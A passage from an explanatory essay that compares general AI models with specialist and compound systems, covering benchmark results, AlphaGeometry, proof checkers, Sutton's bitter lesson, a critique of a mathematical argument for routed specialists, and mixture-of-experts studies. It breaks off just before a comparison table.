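General models now do some work at the level of leading human specialists. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a solution to another Millennium Prize Problem in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, and had also written out its results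 in Lean.

By September 2025, Google's Gemini had reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the main university programming contest. OpenAI has built what it calls an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

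These achievements disprove the strong claim that each trained model does only one kind of task. The weaker claim that general models are much better at some things than others is easier to defend.

### Where general models still fail

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 general models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. For a stricter score, a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. On this measure the same five averaged 85.8%.

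The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of the groups. It did so in 92.4% of them because its errors were concentrated in the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed every time, and the other half came from questions that it got right on some tries.

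About 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, mainly misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. More computation before answering did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score on mathematical and step-by-step tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. People, by contrast, did best on vision and worst on the mathematical and verbal questions, where they had no calculator.

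This unevenness occurs even within a single task. The questions came in groups of four variants, and among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any error had an error on only one variant. For example, a general model may count the mugs correctly in three pictures and miscount them in the fourth, whereas a model that lacked the ability to count should fail on all four. This makes a general model's weaknesses hard to list in advance, and so hard to cover by adding one specialist for each.

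Such failures are less common in ordinary use than on the exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to answer the same question four times.

The gap between models and people is much larger on harder visual tests. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions about images, and its creators checked that people could solve each one. The best of the eight models tested got 65.6% right within three tries.

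### Specialists against general models

Specialized systems still beat general ones in some direct comparisons. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to questions that doctors had asked at work, without knowing which system had written which. One system was OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians. The other three were general models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in about 15%, and rated the two equal in the rest. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, source quality and how easily its sources could be checked.

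The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys, so the test probably favoured it. But it also came first on questions from HealthBench, a separate medical test, though its average margin of wins over losses for accuracy was 14 percentage points there, down from 25. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites another evaluation with the opposite result, in which three general models outperformed two specialised clinical tools.

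Results in science conflict in the same way:

- *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights on verified facts about neuroscience. It beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by an average of 4.8 percentage points on questions that required several linked facts, and its lead grew with the number of links.
- *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions about experimental evidence, including images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four models specialised for science averaged 25.0%.
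- *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compared a large general science model with a biology specialist trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.14 against 2.57 on predicting how brightly a protein fluoresces, and 72.70 against 19.79 on classifying enzymes.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of specialising. Gemini had no extra neuroscience training, and the paper predicts that similar training would improve a model of its size too. Intern-S1-Pro was larger than the model it was compared with, and its developers had rewritten the shared data in more fluent language. The science test did not control for size either. Most plausibly, narrow training improves a model in its own field but can't make up for a large enough difference in general ability.

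The systems that count as specialists have also changed. Doctorina, the clinical product in the comparison with physicians, consists of specialised components built around general language models. It is specialised largely in how those components divide up a consultation. Other specialist medical systems still rely on their own training data, such as scans or heart signals. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes keeping these systems and having a general model coordinate them with human clinicians, partly because medical foundation models are difficult to develop.

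### What "task-specific" still describes

People who call machine learning task-specific may mean that a model has a narrow objective, that it has narrow abilities, or that it stops learning once it is in use. A model can have one of these limits without the others.

Engineers still train models towards objectives they choose in advance, but a model trained on a single objective, such as next-token prediction, can have many abilities.

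Many specialist systems still have narrow abilities, but general models no longer do. When they fail on easy questions, the failures are scattered through tasks they usually do well. The researcher Matthew Barnett has used this shift from narrow to general models as an objection to Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of separate services.

The third meaning still largely applies. Examples in a prompt can change what a model does without changing its weights, but their effect lasts only while they remain in its input. If an analyst explains to a model on Monday how her firm treats leases, she will have to explain it again in a new conversation on Tuesday, unless other software has saved her instructions and adds them to the prompt. Consistent with this, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. Developers can retrain a model on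 what its users have taught it, but they risk catastrophic forgetting if they train on the new material alone. A specialist that reads invoices has the same limitation. When suppliers adopt a new layout, its weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

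## What does a learned model gain from working with other kinds of program?

The analyst's financial-report system is a compound AI system, which *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines as a system that uses several interacting components to carry out AI tasks. The name comes from a February 2024 post by Matei Zaharia and colleagues on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research blog. They wrote that the best results increasingly came from such systems rather than from language models alone.

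Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, give three reasons for combining language models with other components. Language models produce fluent but false statements, have no information from after their training, and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Chen and colleagues conclude that compound systems can do far more than any single model. However, their survey includes only papers that combined a language model with something else, so it is a poor guide to how often combining fails to help.

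### What each partner supplies

Retrieval gives a learned model current facts. A retriever splits documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question the same way, finds the closest matches, and adds those passages to the model's prompt. Developers can then update the system by adding a document instead of retraining the model. But the model can't use a passage that the retriever missed, just as Watson couldn't recover an answer that its search had missed.

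A language model can get exact calculations by writing code. When it multiplies two long numbers without code, it produces the digits one token at a time and can get any of them wrong. If it writes a one-line program instead, the computer does the multiplication exactly, and the remaining risk is that the model chose the wrong formula or numbers. Running the program also takes almost no computing time. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) treats the arrangement of components as a trade-off between accuracy, speed and cost, so using another program can be worthwhile even when the model could do the task alone.

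A search program lets a learned model look ahead. In chess, the model might judge from the current position that capturing the queen is a good move. The search program plays out the capture, tries every reply, and may find one that leads to checkmate two moves later. This requires exact rules for what each move does, which most office work lacks.

A proof checker provides limited certainty. Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier results. It doesn't need to be able to find proofs. It also cannot check whether the statement written in Lean means what the mathematician intended, so people still have to do that.

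### How AlphaGeometry works

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program, solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Its developers also tested several of its parts separately, so their results show what a learned model can gain from working with other kinds of program. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry's two components.

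The first component is a symbolic engine, which contains rules for deriving new facts from old ones and algebra for angles, ratios and lengths. It applies both repeatedly until no new facts appear. Its deductions are reliable, but they are limited to points already in the diagram. Many hard problems require an extra point, which could go in infinitely many places. The second component, a language model, proposes where to put it.

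On the simplest example in the paper, the two work as follows:

1. The problem gives a triangle ABC in which AB and AC are equal, and asks for a proof that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine derives what it can and stops short of the goal.
2. The language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again. As Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* explains, the triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching pairs of equal sides, so their angles match too, and this proves the result.

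If the engine fails again, the model proposes another point. AlphaGeometry continues for up to 16 rounds and keeps the 512 most promising sequences of proposals at each round. It needed three added points to solve one problem from the 2015 Olympiad.

The engine also produced the model's training data. The developers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, let the engine derive facts from them, and traced each fact back to the conditions its proof used. Some proofs relied on a point that the statement of the fact did not need, and these points became the examples from which the model learned to make proposals. After removing duplicates, the developers had 100 million theorems with proofs, and 9 million of the proofs contained at least one extra point.

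### What each part solved alone

Trinh and colleagues tested several combinations on 30 Olympiad problems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for proposing points | 18 |
| Engine, with AlphaGeometry's own language model | 25 |

More computing time would not have helped the engine alone, because it had already derived everything it could. Trinh and colleagues ran 250 copies of the version with hand-written rules in parallel for an hour and a half, which gave it about as much computation as AlphaGeometry. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a composite system can beat its strongest component, and that the learned model contributed more than extra computation would have.

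The choice of model mattered a great deal. GPT-4, a far larger general model, added one problem to the engine's total, while AlphaGeometry's own model, with 151 million weights, added 11. Training on the engine's ordinary deductions seems to have been important, because a version trained only on proofs with extra points solved 21 problems in total. A proposed point is useful only if this particular engine can then finish the proof, so the model had to learn which points would let it do so.

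The test had only thirty problems and included only problems that AlphaGeometry's special language could express. On a broader set of 231 problems, including textbook exercises, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2%. The learned model therefore helped most on the hardest problems.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that improved the model, the engine and the connection between them. The model's input now included a list of facts the engine had already derived. Several searches ran in parallel and saved useful facts to a shared database, much as Hearsay-II's components did. On its own, the new engine solved 16 of 50 Olympiad problems. The full system solved 42, slightly more than the average gold medallist's 40.9. OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning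 model solved none.

### Many guesses and one checker

AlphaGeometry can afford to make bad proposals, because a useless point costs some computing time but never produces a false proof. The same principle applies whenever one component proposes answers and another checks them. If each try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

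If a model has a 2% chance of being right on each independent try, 100 tries will include a right answer 87% of the time. A perfect checker would pick it out, turning a very poor proposer into a fairly good solver.

An imperfect checker changes the result dramatically. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.29$$

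In 100 tries, the checker accepts about two right answers and five wrong ones. More tries do not improve this ratio, since in 1,000 it would accept about 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones. Cutting the checker's false acceptance rate to 0.1% would raise the share of accepted answers that are right to 95%. With the same checker, a proposer that succeeded 20% of the time would raise it to 83%.

A proof checker is more useful than a checker that catches only most errors. Software tests are a common example of the weaker kind, because a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. Language models used as checkers are also weaker in this way. Lee and colleagues cite research in which a single model often missed errors when evaluating complex code, and combining several evaluators reduced the problem.

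The 87% also depends on the tries being independent. If the proposer always solves the same two problems in every 100 and never solves the others, its average success rate is still 2%, but 100 tries at each problem will solve no more than one try did. Chervonyi and colleagues' results lie between these extremes. On 26 problems that needed an extra point, a single try solved two, and 32 varied tries solved nine. If every problem had been equally hard and every try independent, 32 tries should have solved about 24. The comparison is rough because the single try always took the model's most likely output. Even so, repeated guessing clearly helped less than the formula implies, and solving many more problems required the full search.

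### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a well-known opponent of adding hand-built programs to learned models. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped in the short term, but that general methods using more computation later did better. Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which lets methods that improve with more computation overtake those that depend on human knowledge.

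Sutton gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In vision, hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes gave way to neural networks. His speech example includes a 1970s American research competition, for which Carnegie Mellon built Hearsay-II and HARPY. HARPY fits the lesson only in part, because its wider search still relied on a grammar and pronunciations that people had written. Sutton also chose examples that support his view and did not look for cases where built-in knowledge has lasted.

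Sutton's bitter lesson is compatible with composite systems. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows, and a Go program combines both when it uses a learned judgement of positions to guide its search. If the lesson holds, learned models will replace programs whose value comes from human expertise in a subject.

AlphaGeometry supported this prediction in one respect, because it solved 25 problems when a learned model proposed which points to add, compared with 18 when hand-written rules did. But the engine that finished the proofs still consisted of geometry rules that people had chosen.

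### The geometry engine becomes optional

In 2024 AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, attempted the Olympiad problems together. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reports that they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, AlphaProof solved three in algebra and number theory, and neither solved the two in combinatorics. Some solutions took up to three days.

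A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points and reached the gold-medal standard. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it worked in ordinary language throughout and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit. In 2024, experts had first translated the problems into formal languages. According to The Decoder, the 2025 model used no external tools. An OpenAI model also scored 35 points that year, and in July 2026 a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first to score a perfect 42, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

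Chervonyi and colleagues had seen signs of this change a few months before the 2025 contest. They found that their language models could both propose points and write full geometry proofs, and suggested such models might eventually work without a symbolic engine.

Google did help Gemini in other ways, by training it on data about proving theorems, giving it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and adding hints about Olympiad questions to its instructions. Gemini also explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering. So the general model replaced the geometry engine but kept some search within its own procedure, which is consistent with Sutton's claim that search remains useful for longer than expertise about a subject.

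The Olympiad results can't show how much of the improvement came from dropping any one component, because the model, its training and the problems all changed between 2024 and 2025. A better measure is to run one model on the same test with and without a tool, and repeat the comparison with its successor. If the gap shrinks because the score without the tool has risen, the model can now do some of what it previously needed the tool for. The test also has to suit the tool, because a web search can raise a score by finding the published answers, and a calculator will make no difference on questions without arithmetic.

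### Why proof checkers remain

AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom Math, dropped the geometry engine but kept a proof checker, Lean. It competed in the December 2025 Putnam exam, a very difficult mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver Solves All Problems at Putnam 2025* (2026), it solved all 12 problems in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. One of the 12 involved the centre of the circle through a triangle's corners. In *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Zhao (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that a geometry engine "Is Not A Must-Have".

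A geometry engine supplies steps of a proof, so a model that learns to produce the same steps no longer needs it. Lean independently checks whether the steps are valid. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people who want to rely on one of its proofs still need a way to check that proof. Asking the same model to check it gives weaker evidence, because whatever caused an error may also cause the model to miss it.

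The proof checker becomes more valuable as proofs get longer. Human graders marked Gemini's Olympiad solutions and found most of them easy to follow, but nobody could mark the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof by hand in a reasonable time.

Checkers have become part of ordinary mathematical research too. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how AxiomProver translates a researcher's question into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. By May 2026, five leading journals had accepted papers based on its proofs, each with an explanation written by human mathematicians. In October 2026 Axiom Math, which develops AxiomProver, announced a proof of a conjecture about polynomials in three variables after weeks of collaboration between people and AI. AxiomProver had verified the main theorems and the essential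 argument in Lean.

Retrieval and code also seem likely to remain useful. A model cannot learn next month's accounts from training done today, so it will have to retrieve them. It could in principle learn to do any calculation that a calculator can, but it would use far more computation to get the same number. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) describes language models calling outside programs both to get up-to-date information and to perform computations.

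### What gets lost between components

A learned model that works with another program needs an interface, which can pass on only what its format allows. The first AlphaGeometry's language could express 66% of the Olympiad geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024. The second version's language covered 88%, but still excluded inequalities and three-dimensional geometry. Translation sometimes failed even when the language could express a problem. Chervonyi and colleagues had Gemini translate 44 such problems, and it succeeded with 33, so a fully automatic system would fail on a quarter of them before the engine started. In 2025, Gemini avoided this loss by reading the contest problems in their original wording.

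The same choice is starker in self-driving cars. In a modular design, a perception program turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Another program predicts where the objects will go, and a planner chooses a path. The alternative is a single network that takes in the sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. All of its weights are trained together, which engineers call end-to-end training.

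Suppose a cyclist glances over one shoulder before turning left. The cameras record the glance, but if the list passed to the planner contains only "cyclist, 12 metres ahead, 18 km/h", the planner can't use it. A designer could add an entry for head direction and another for hand signals, but would have to think of each one in advance. A single network has no fixed list, so training can keep information about the glance if it helps to predict what a good driver would do next.

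An interface can also discard uncertainty. If the perception program gives a 60% chance that an object is a plastic bag and a 40% chance that it is a dog, but passes on only the likelier label, the planner may drive straight at a dog. A modular system can easily avoid this by passing both probabilities to the planner.

The modular car is easier to inspect and change. When it brakes for no apparent reason, an engineer can check the list of detected objects and find one that was not really there. Engineers can also test the perception program separately on labelled images, replace it without rebuilding the planner, and write an explicit rule that the car must stop at red lights. With a single network, they have to infer the cause of a mistake from the car's behaviour, and they may need many more examples of a rare situation to correct it. The better design depends on whether more accidents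 would come from information the interface discards or from faults engineers cannot find.

One compromise keeps the neural networks separate but lets training determine what passes between them, as Figure did with the two networks in Helix. The networks in a car could still produce a list of objects for engineers to inspect, while the planner received more information than the list contains.

Training cannot send corrections back through a web search or a proof checker the way it could through Helix's shared list. Lee and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty in improving compound systems. Some researchers use written criticism instead. In TextGrad, one language model compares the system's answer with a reference answer and describes what is wrong. Another turns this into suggestions for each component, working backwards from the last, and a third rewrites the components' prompts.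 The method can improve a system without changing any weights, but imprecision in the criticism accumulates as it passes from one component to the next, and systems with more components need more calls to a language model.

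## Do combined specialists learn more efficiently than one general model?

Developers can train several models, each on part of the work, and then combine them. In *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that specialists with a router need far less data than a single general model to reach the same accuracy. The paper has no experiments, so its case depends on its assumptions.

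### No free lunch

Liao and colleagues begin with the no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen. Suppose a program must predict whether it will rain tomorrow from records of the last three days' weather. If every sequence of wet and dry days is equally likely, half of the four-day sequences that match those records end in rain, so no method can be right more than half the time on average.

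The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't favour specialists. A router with ten specialists is also a learning method, so averaged over all possible problems, it does no better than a single network or random guessing. A method has an advantage only if its assumptions suit the problems it is used on. Liao and colleagues accept this and argue that real problems have a structure that suits specialists. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues instead that real problems share a great deal of structure, which the built-in preferences of neural networks already fit well, so the theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice.

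### Small tasks in a large space

Liao and colleagues treat each input as a list of D numbers, or a point in a space with D dimensions. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space. Most points in that space look like static. Photographs of one person's face might vary mainly with the angle of the head, the light and the expression, so they lie on a surface with only a few dimensions, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional but sits in a three-dimensional room. Liao and colleagues assume that the world contains K tasks, each with its own surface of about d dimensions, where d is much smaller than D, and its own rule for the right answer.

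The number of examples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Ten evenly spaced examples cover a line with gaps of a tenth of its length. The same spacing takes 100 examples in a square, 1,000 in a cube, and 10²⁰ in a 20-dimensional cube. In general, N examples in D dimensions leave gaps of about N^(-1/D) of the side length. If the right answer changes gradually from point to point, the error is about the same size as the gaps.

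The paper assumes that a single model has to cover all D dimensions, while each specialist covers only its own surface, using its share of the examples. Adding up the specialists' errors gives roughly:

$$E_{\text{single}} \approx N^{-1/D} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{specialists}} \approx K\,N^{-1/d}$$

Suppose D is 20, d is 4, K is 10 and the target error is 0.1. Ignoring constants, the single model needs 10²⁰ examples. For the specialists, N^(1/4) must equal 100, so they need 10⁸ examples, a trillion times fewer.

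In Liao and colleagues' formulas, the ratio of the specialists' error to the single model's follows a power law as data grows, although they describe the specialists' error as falling exponentially faster. In this example, the ratio is 10 × N^(-1/5), so doubling the data lowers it by only 13%, and the specialists do worse until N reaches 100,000. The saving grows exponentially only with the difference between D and d.

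### One network can find the surfaces too

Nearly all of the trillionfold saving comes from assuming that the single model must cover all 20 dimensions. Inputs never occur in most of that space, so a network doesn't need to be accurate there. Liao and colleagues give each specialist a map of its own surface but give the single model no information about the structure of the data.

Theory suggests that a single network can adapt to this structure by itself. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that when the data lie on a smooth surface, the number of examples a common type of deep network needs grows with d instead of D. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) extends this to data that do not form a smooth surface. Some much simpler methods, including one that predicts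 from the nearest known examples, also adapt in this way under stricter conditions.

The union of ten four-dimensional surfaces is still four-dimensional. Covering one surface with gaps of 0.1 takes 10⁴ examples, so covering all ten takes 10⁵. A single network that adapts to the data would therefore need about 10⁵ examples instead of 10²⁰, so the specialists would lose their advantage.

The single network and the specialists both need about 10⁵ examples with the specialists' errors averaged. Liao and colleagues give a figure of 10⁸ for the specialists only because they add the ten specialists' errors together. The expected error of the whole system is an average of those errors, because each input belongs to one task and goes to one specialist.

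The theorems about adaptation concern the best network of a given kind, which ordinary training may not find. They undermine the proof that specialists learn more efficiently, but experiments are needed to show whether a single model does as well in practice.

### The average trap

Liao and colleagues have another argument, which does not depend on dimensions. A single model uses one set of weights for every task, and the best weights for one task may be wrong for another. They call the resulting loss the "average trap". For a model with a single weight w, the penalty is approximately:

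$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, h_k\,(w - w_k)^2$$

Here w_k is the best weight for task k, α_k is the task's share of the work, and h_k measures how sharply its error rises as w moves away from w_k. Suppose two equally common tasks have best weights of 1 and 3, and h is 1 for both. The best compromise is 2, with a penalty of 0.5. If the error on the second task rises three times as sharply, the compromise moves to 2.5 and the penalty grows to 0.75. Most of that penalty comes from the first task, because the compromise is closer to the best weight for the more sensitive second task.

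This is a case of negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a model worse at another. A slightly larger network could avoid it. With two weights and an input that identifies the task, the model can use 1 for the first task and 3 for the second, and the penalty disappears. Large networks can also have many equally good settings for each task, some of which may suit several tasks at once. The problem therefore mainly affects networks that are too small for everything they have to learn, and insufficient size is one explanation for Gato's weak results on Atari games. But when Liao and colleagues compare error rates, they assume that the models have ample capacity, so their two arguments apply under nearly opposite conditions.

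The formula also leaves out positive transfer, in which learning one task helps with another. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) further trained a general model with 7 billion weights on mathematical data. This raised its score on a programming test from 12.8 to 25.0, but also caused negative transfer, lowering its score on trivia questions from 58.5 to 37.1.

Liao and colleagues do allow for tasks that partly overlap. If γ is the share of structure that the tasks have in common and ε is the target error, they estimate the ratio of the specialists' data needs to the single model's as:

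$$\frac{N_{\text{specialists}}}{N_{\text{single}}} \approx K^{d}\,\varepsilon^{(1-\gamma)(D-d)}$$

They conclude that the specialists keep an exponential advantage whenever γ is below 1. In the earlier example, however, the ratio rises from 10⁻¹² with no overlap to 10⁻⁴ when half the structure is shared and 1 when three quarters is shared. With more overlap than that, the specialists need more data than the single model, unless the target error is smaller. This calculation still assumes that the single model has to cover all 20 dimensions.

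### How many specialists?

A system of specialists also makes routing mistakes. On average, these add error equal to the chance of choosing the wrong specialist multiplied by the extra error that results. Liao and colleagues estimate that a neural router's error rate grows with the square root of K/R, where K is the number of specialists and R is the number of examples used to train the router. With 100,000 examples and constants ignored, it would misroute 1% of inputs among ten specialists and 10% among 1,000. A router built from decision trees scales better but may be unable to represent complicated boundaries between tasks. Each mistake also adds more error as specialists become narrower, because the wrong one has less in common with the right one.

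Adding this cost to the specialists' own errors gives a bound on the error of the whole system:

$$E \lesssim \frac{K\,C}{N^{1/d}} + E_{\text{routing}}(K)$$

C is a constant. As written, both terms rise with K, so one specialist would be best. Liao and colleagues say that the first term falls as K grows and the second rises, so some intermediate number of specialists is best. That conclusion holds only if d falls as the tasks are divided more finely.

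The dimension d also has to fall quickly as specialists are added. With 10⁸ examples, ten specialists, d equal to 4 and C equal to 1, the first term is 0.1. Moving to 100 specialists raises it to 1 if d stays at 4, and to about 0.22 if d falls to 3. Only a fall to 2 brings a clear improvement, to 0.01. Dividing a task does not necessarily reduce its dimensions, just as cutting a sheet of paper in half leaves two smaller sheets that are still two-dimensional. A specialist in faces seen exactly from the front has one less thing to learn because the angle of the head is fixed, but a specialist in faces turned somewhat to the left still has to handle a range of angles.

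### One model against sixteen

In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026), Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple compared specialists with a general model given the same total amount of training. They sorted a large collection of web text into 16 groups by meaning. They trained one model on all of it for a while, then made 16 copies and continued training each on a single group. At test time, a router sent each question to the copy whose group it most resembled.

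If the shared phase uses D₁ tokens and each of the 16 specialists then trains on D₂ more, the total is D₁ + 16D₂ tokens. A token in the shared phase can improve all 16 specialists, but a later token improves only one. The best time to split depends on how much the groups have in common.

For models with 1.3 billion weights, the results were as follows:

- With no shared phase, the specialists did much worse than one general model.
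- When the team split the model after about 40 billion tokens, the specialists performed about as well as the general model.
- When the team chose the time of the split with a formula fitted to earlier runs, the specialists did 1.5–2% better on question-answering tests.

In the last case, the total budget was 720 billion tokens, of which the shared phase used 340 billion, leaving about 24 billion for each specialist. Specialisation therefore helped, but only after a lot of shared training. Larger models needed a longer shared phase before splitting helped at all.

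The number of specialists also mattered. Four specialists did better than 16 or 64 after a short shared phase, but 16 caught up with four after a longer one. This supports the idea that a system can have too many specialists, though for a different reason than in Liao and colleagues' formula. With more specialists, each gets less training and depends more on what they learned together.

Some of the gain probably came from extra capacity. Each question uses a single specialist, so answering it takes about as much computation as with the general model, but the 16 specialists hold 16 times as many weights in total. Seto and colleagues isolated this effect by training very small models to memorise two invented phone books with 80,000 entries each. When the books were identical, more shared training was always better. When they had half their entries or none in common and total training was limited,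 accuracy was highest when 20–40% of the training was shared. Accuracy fell towards zero as that proportion approached 100%, because one model could not memorise both books accurately.

Capacity may also explain the study's estimate that, at large budgets, a single model would need up to 50 times as much data to match the specialists' accuracy in predicting text. A small model already trained on a huge amount of text gains little from more. The estimate is less informative about what would happen if developers spent the same budget on a larger general model. In one such comparison, a general model with 6.7 billion weights beat the 1.3-billion-weight specialists, but the 2.7-billion-weight specialists beat it by 0.6%.

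### Experts inside a single model

Many large language models already divide work internally. In an ordinary language model, each layer contains a feed-forward network, a block of weights that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with several such networks side by side, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

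$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, g_i(x) is the weight the router gives it, and T is the set of experts given the highest weights. A layer with 64 experts that uses eight per token stores eight times as many expert weights as it computes with, so the model can store many more weights without needing much more computation. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that models of this kind can use as little as 2–15% of their weights on each token.

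Liao and colleagues cite the success of these models as support for routing work to specialists. But the name "expert" is misleading, because an expert is one part of one layer and cannot answer a question alone. Developers normally train all the experts together, along with the router and the shared layers, so the experts don't have to match any division of tasks a person would choose.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) examined hundreds of experts. They collected the passages in which each expert had its largest effect and asked a language model to describe what those passages had in common. Some experts fitted a broad subject, such as patents and law, but most had narrower roles. One closed brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another completed chemical names, and a third responded to the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

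Lasy and colleagues found less specialization when they looked at everything that sends a token to an expert. For each expert, they took the 20 features of the text that best predicted its selection and grouped similar features together. An expert in a single subject would have had all 20 in one group. Experts in both models averaged about 11 groups, compared with nearly 17 for randomly assigned features. Herbst and colleagues studied one of the same models, so the difference in findings probably comes from the method. An expert can have one clear role where its effect is strongest and still handle many unrelated things elsewhere.

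Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixture. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so they interfere less inside one expert. Training also usually rewards the router for using all the experts about equally, so if a batch of text is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread medical tokens across many experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) likewise found no clear boundaries between subjects at the level of experts. It found specialisation in individual neurons, which often served several subjects.

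Mixture-of-experts models show that using a small part of a network at a time works well. They provide little evidence for dividing the world into K tasks and training a separate model for each, because the division these models learn looks so different from a division by task.

### Joining experts after training

Researchers have also built mixture-of-experts models from separately trained parts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues, at Meta, made three copies of a general model and trained one on mathematics, one on computer code and one on Wikipedia. They then used the feed-forward networks of these copies and of the original as the experts in a single model, and averaged the remaining weights. Finally, they trained the combined model on all the data so that a router could learn which experts to use for each token.

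*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets organisations contribute to a combined model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model. The experts never train together, but each learns to work with the public model and so, indirectly, with the others. When experts were trained without the frozen copy, the combined model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. An optional short stage of router training on public data raised the score from 46.7 to 47.8.

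*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and improve through reinforcement learning. The team added experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety to an existing model.

The table compares each method with training on everything together. The scores come from different sets of tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

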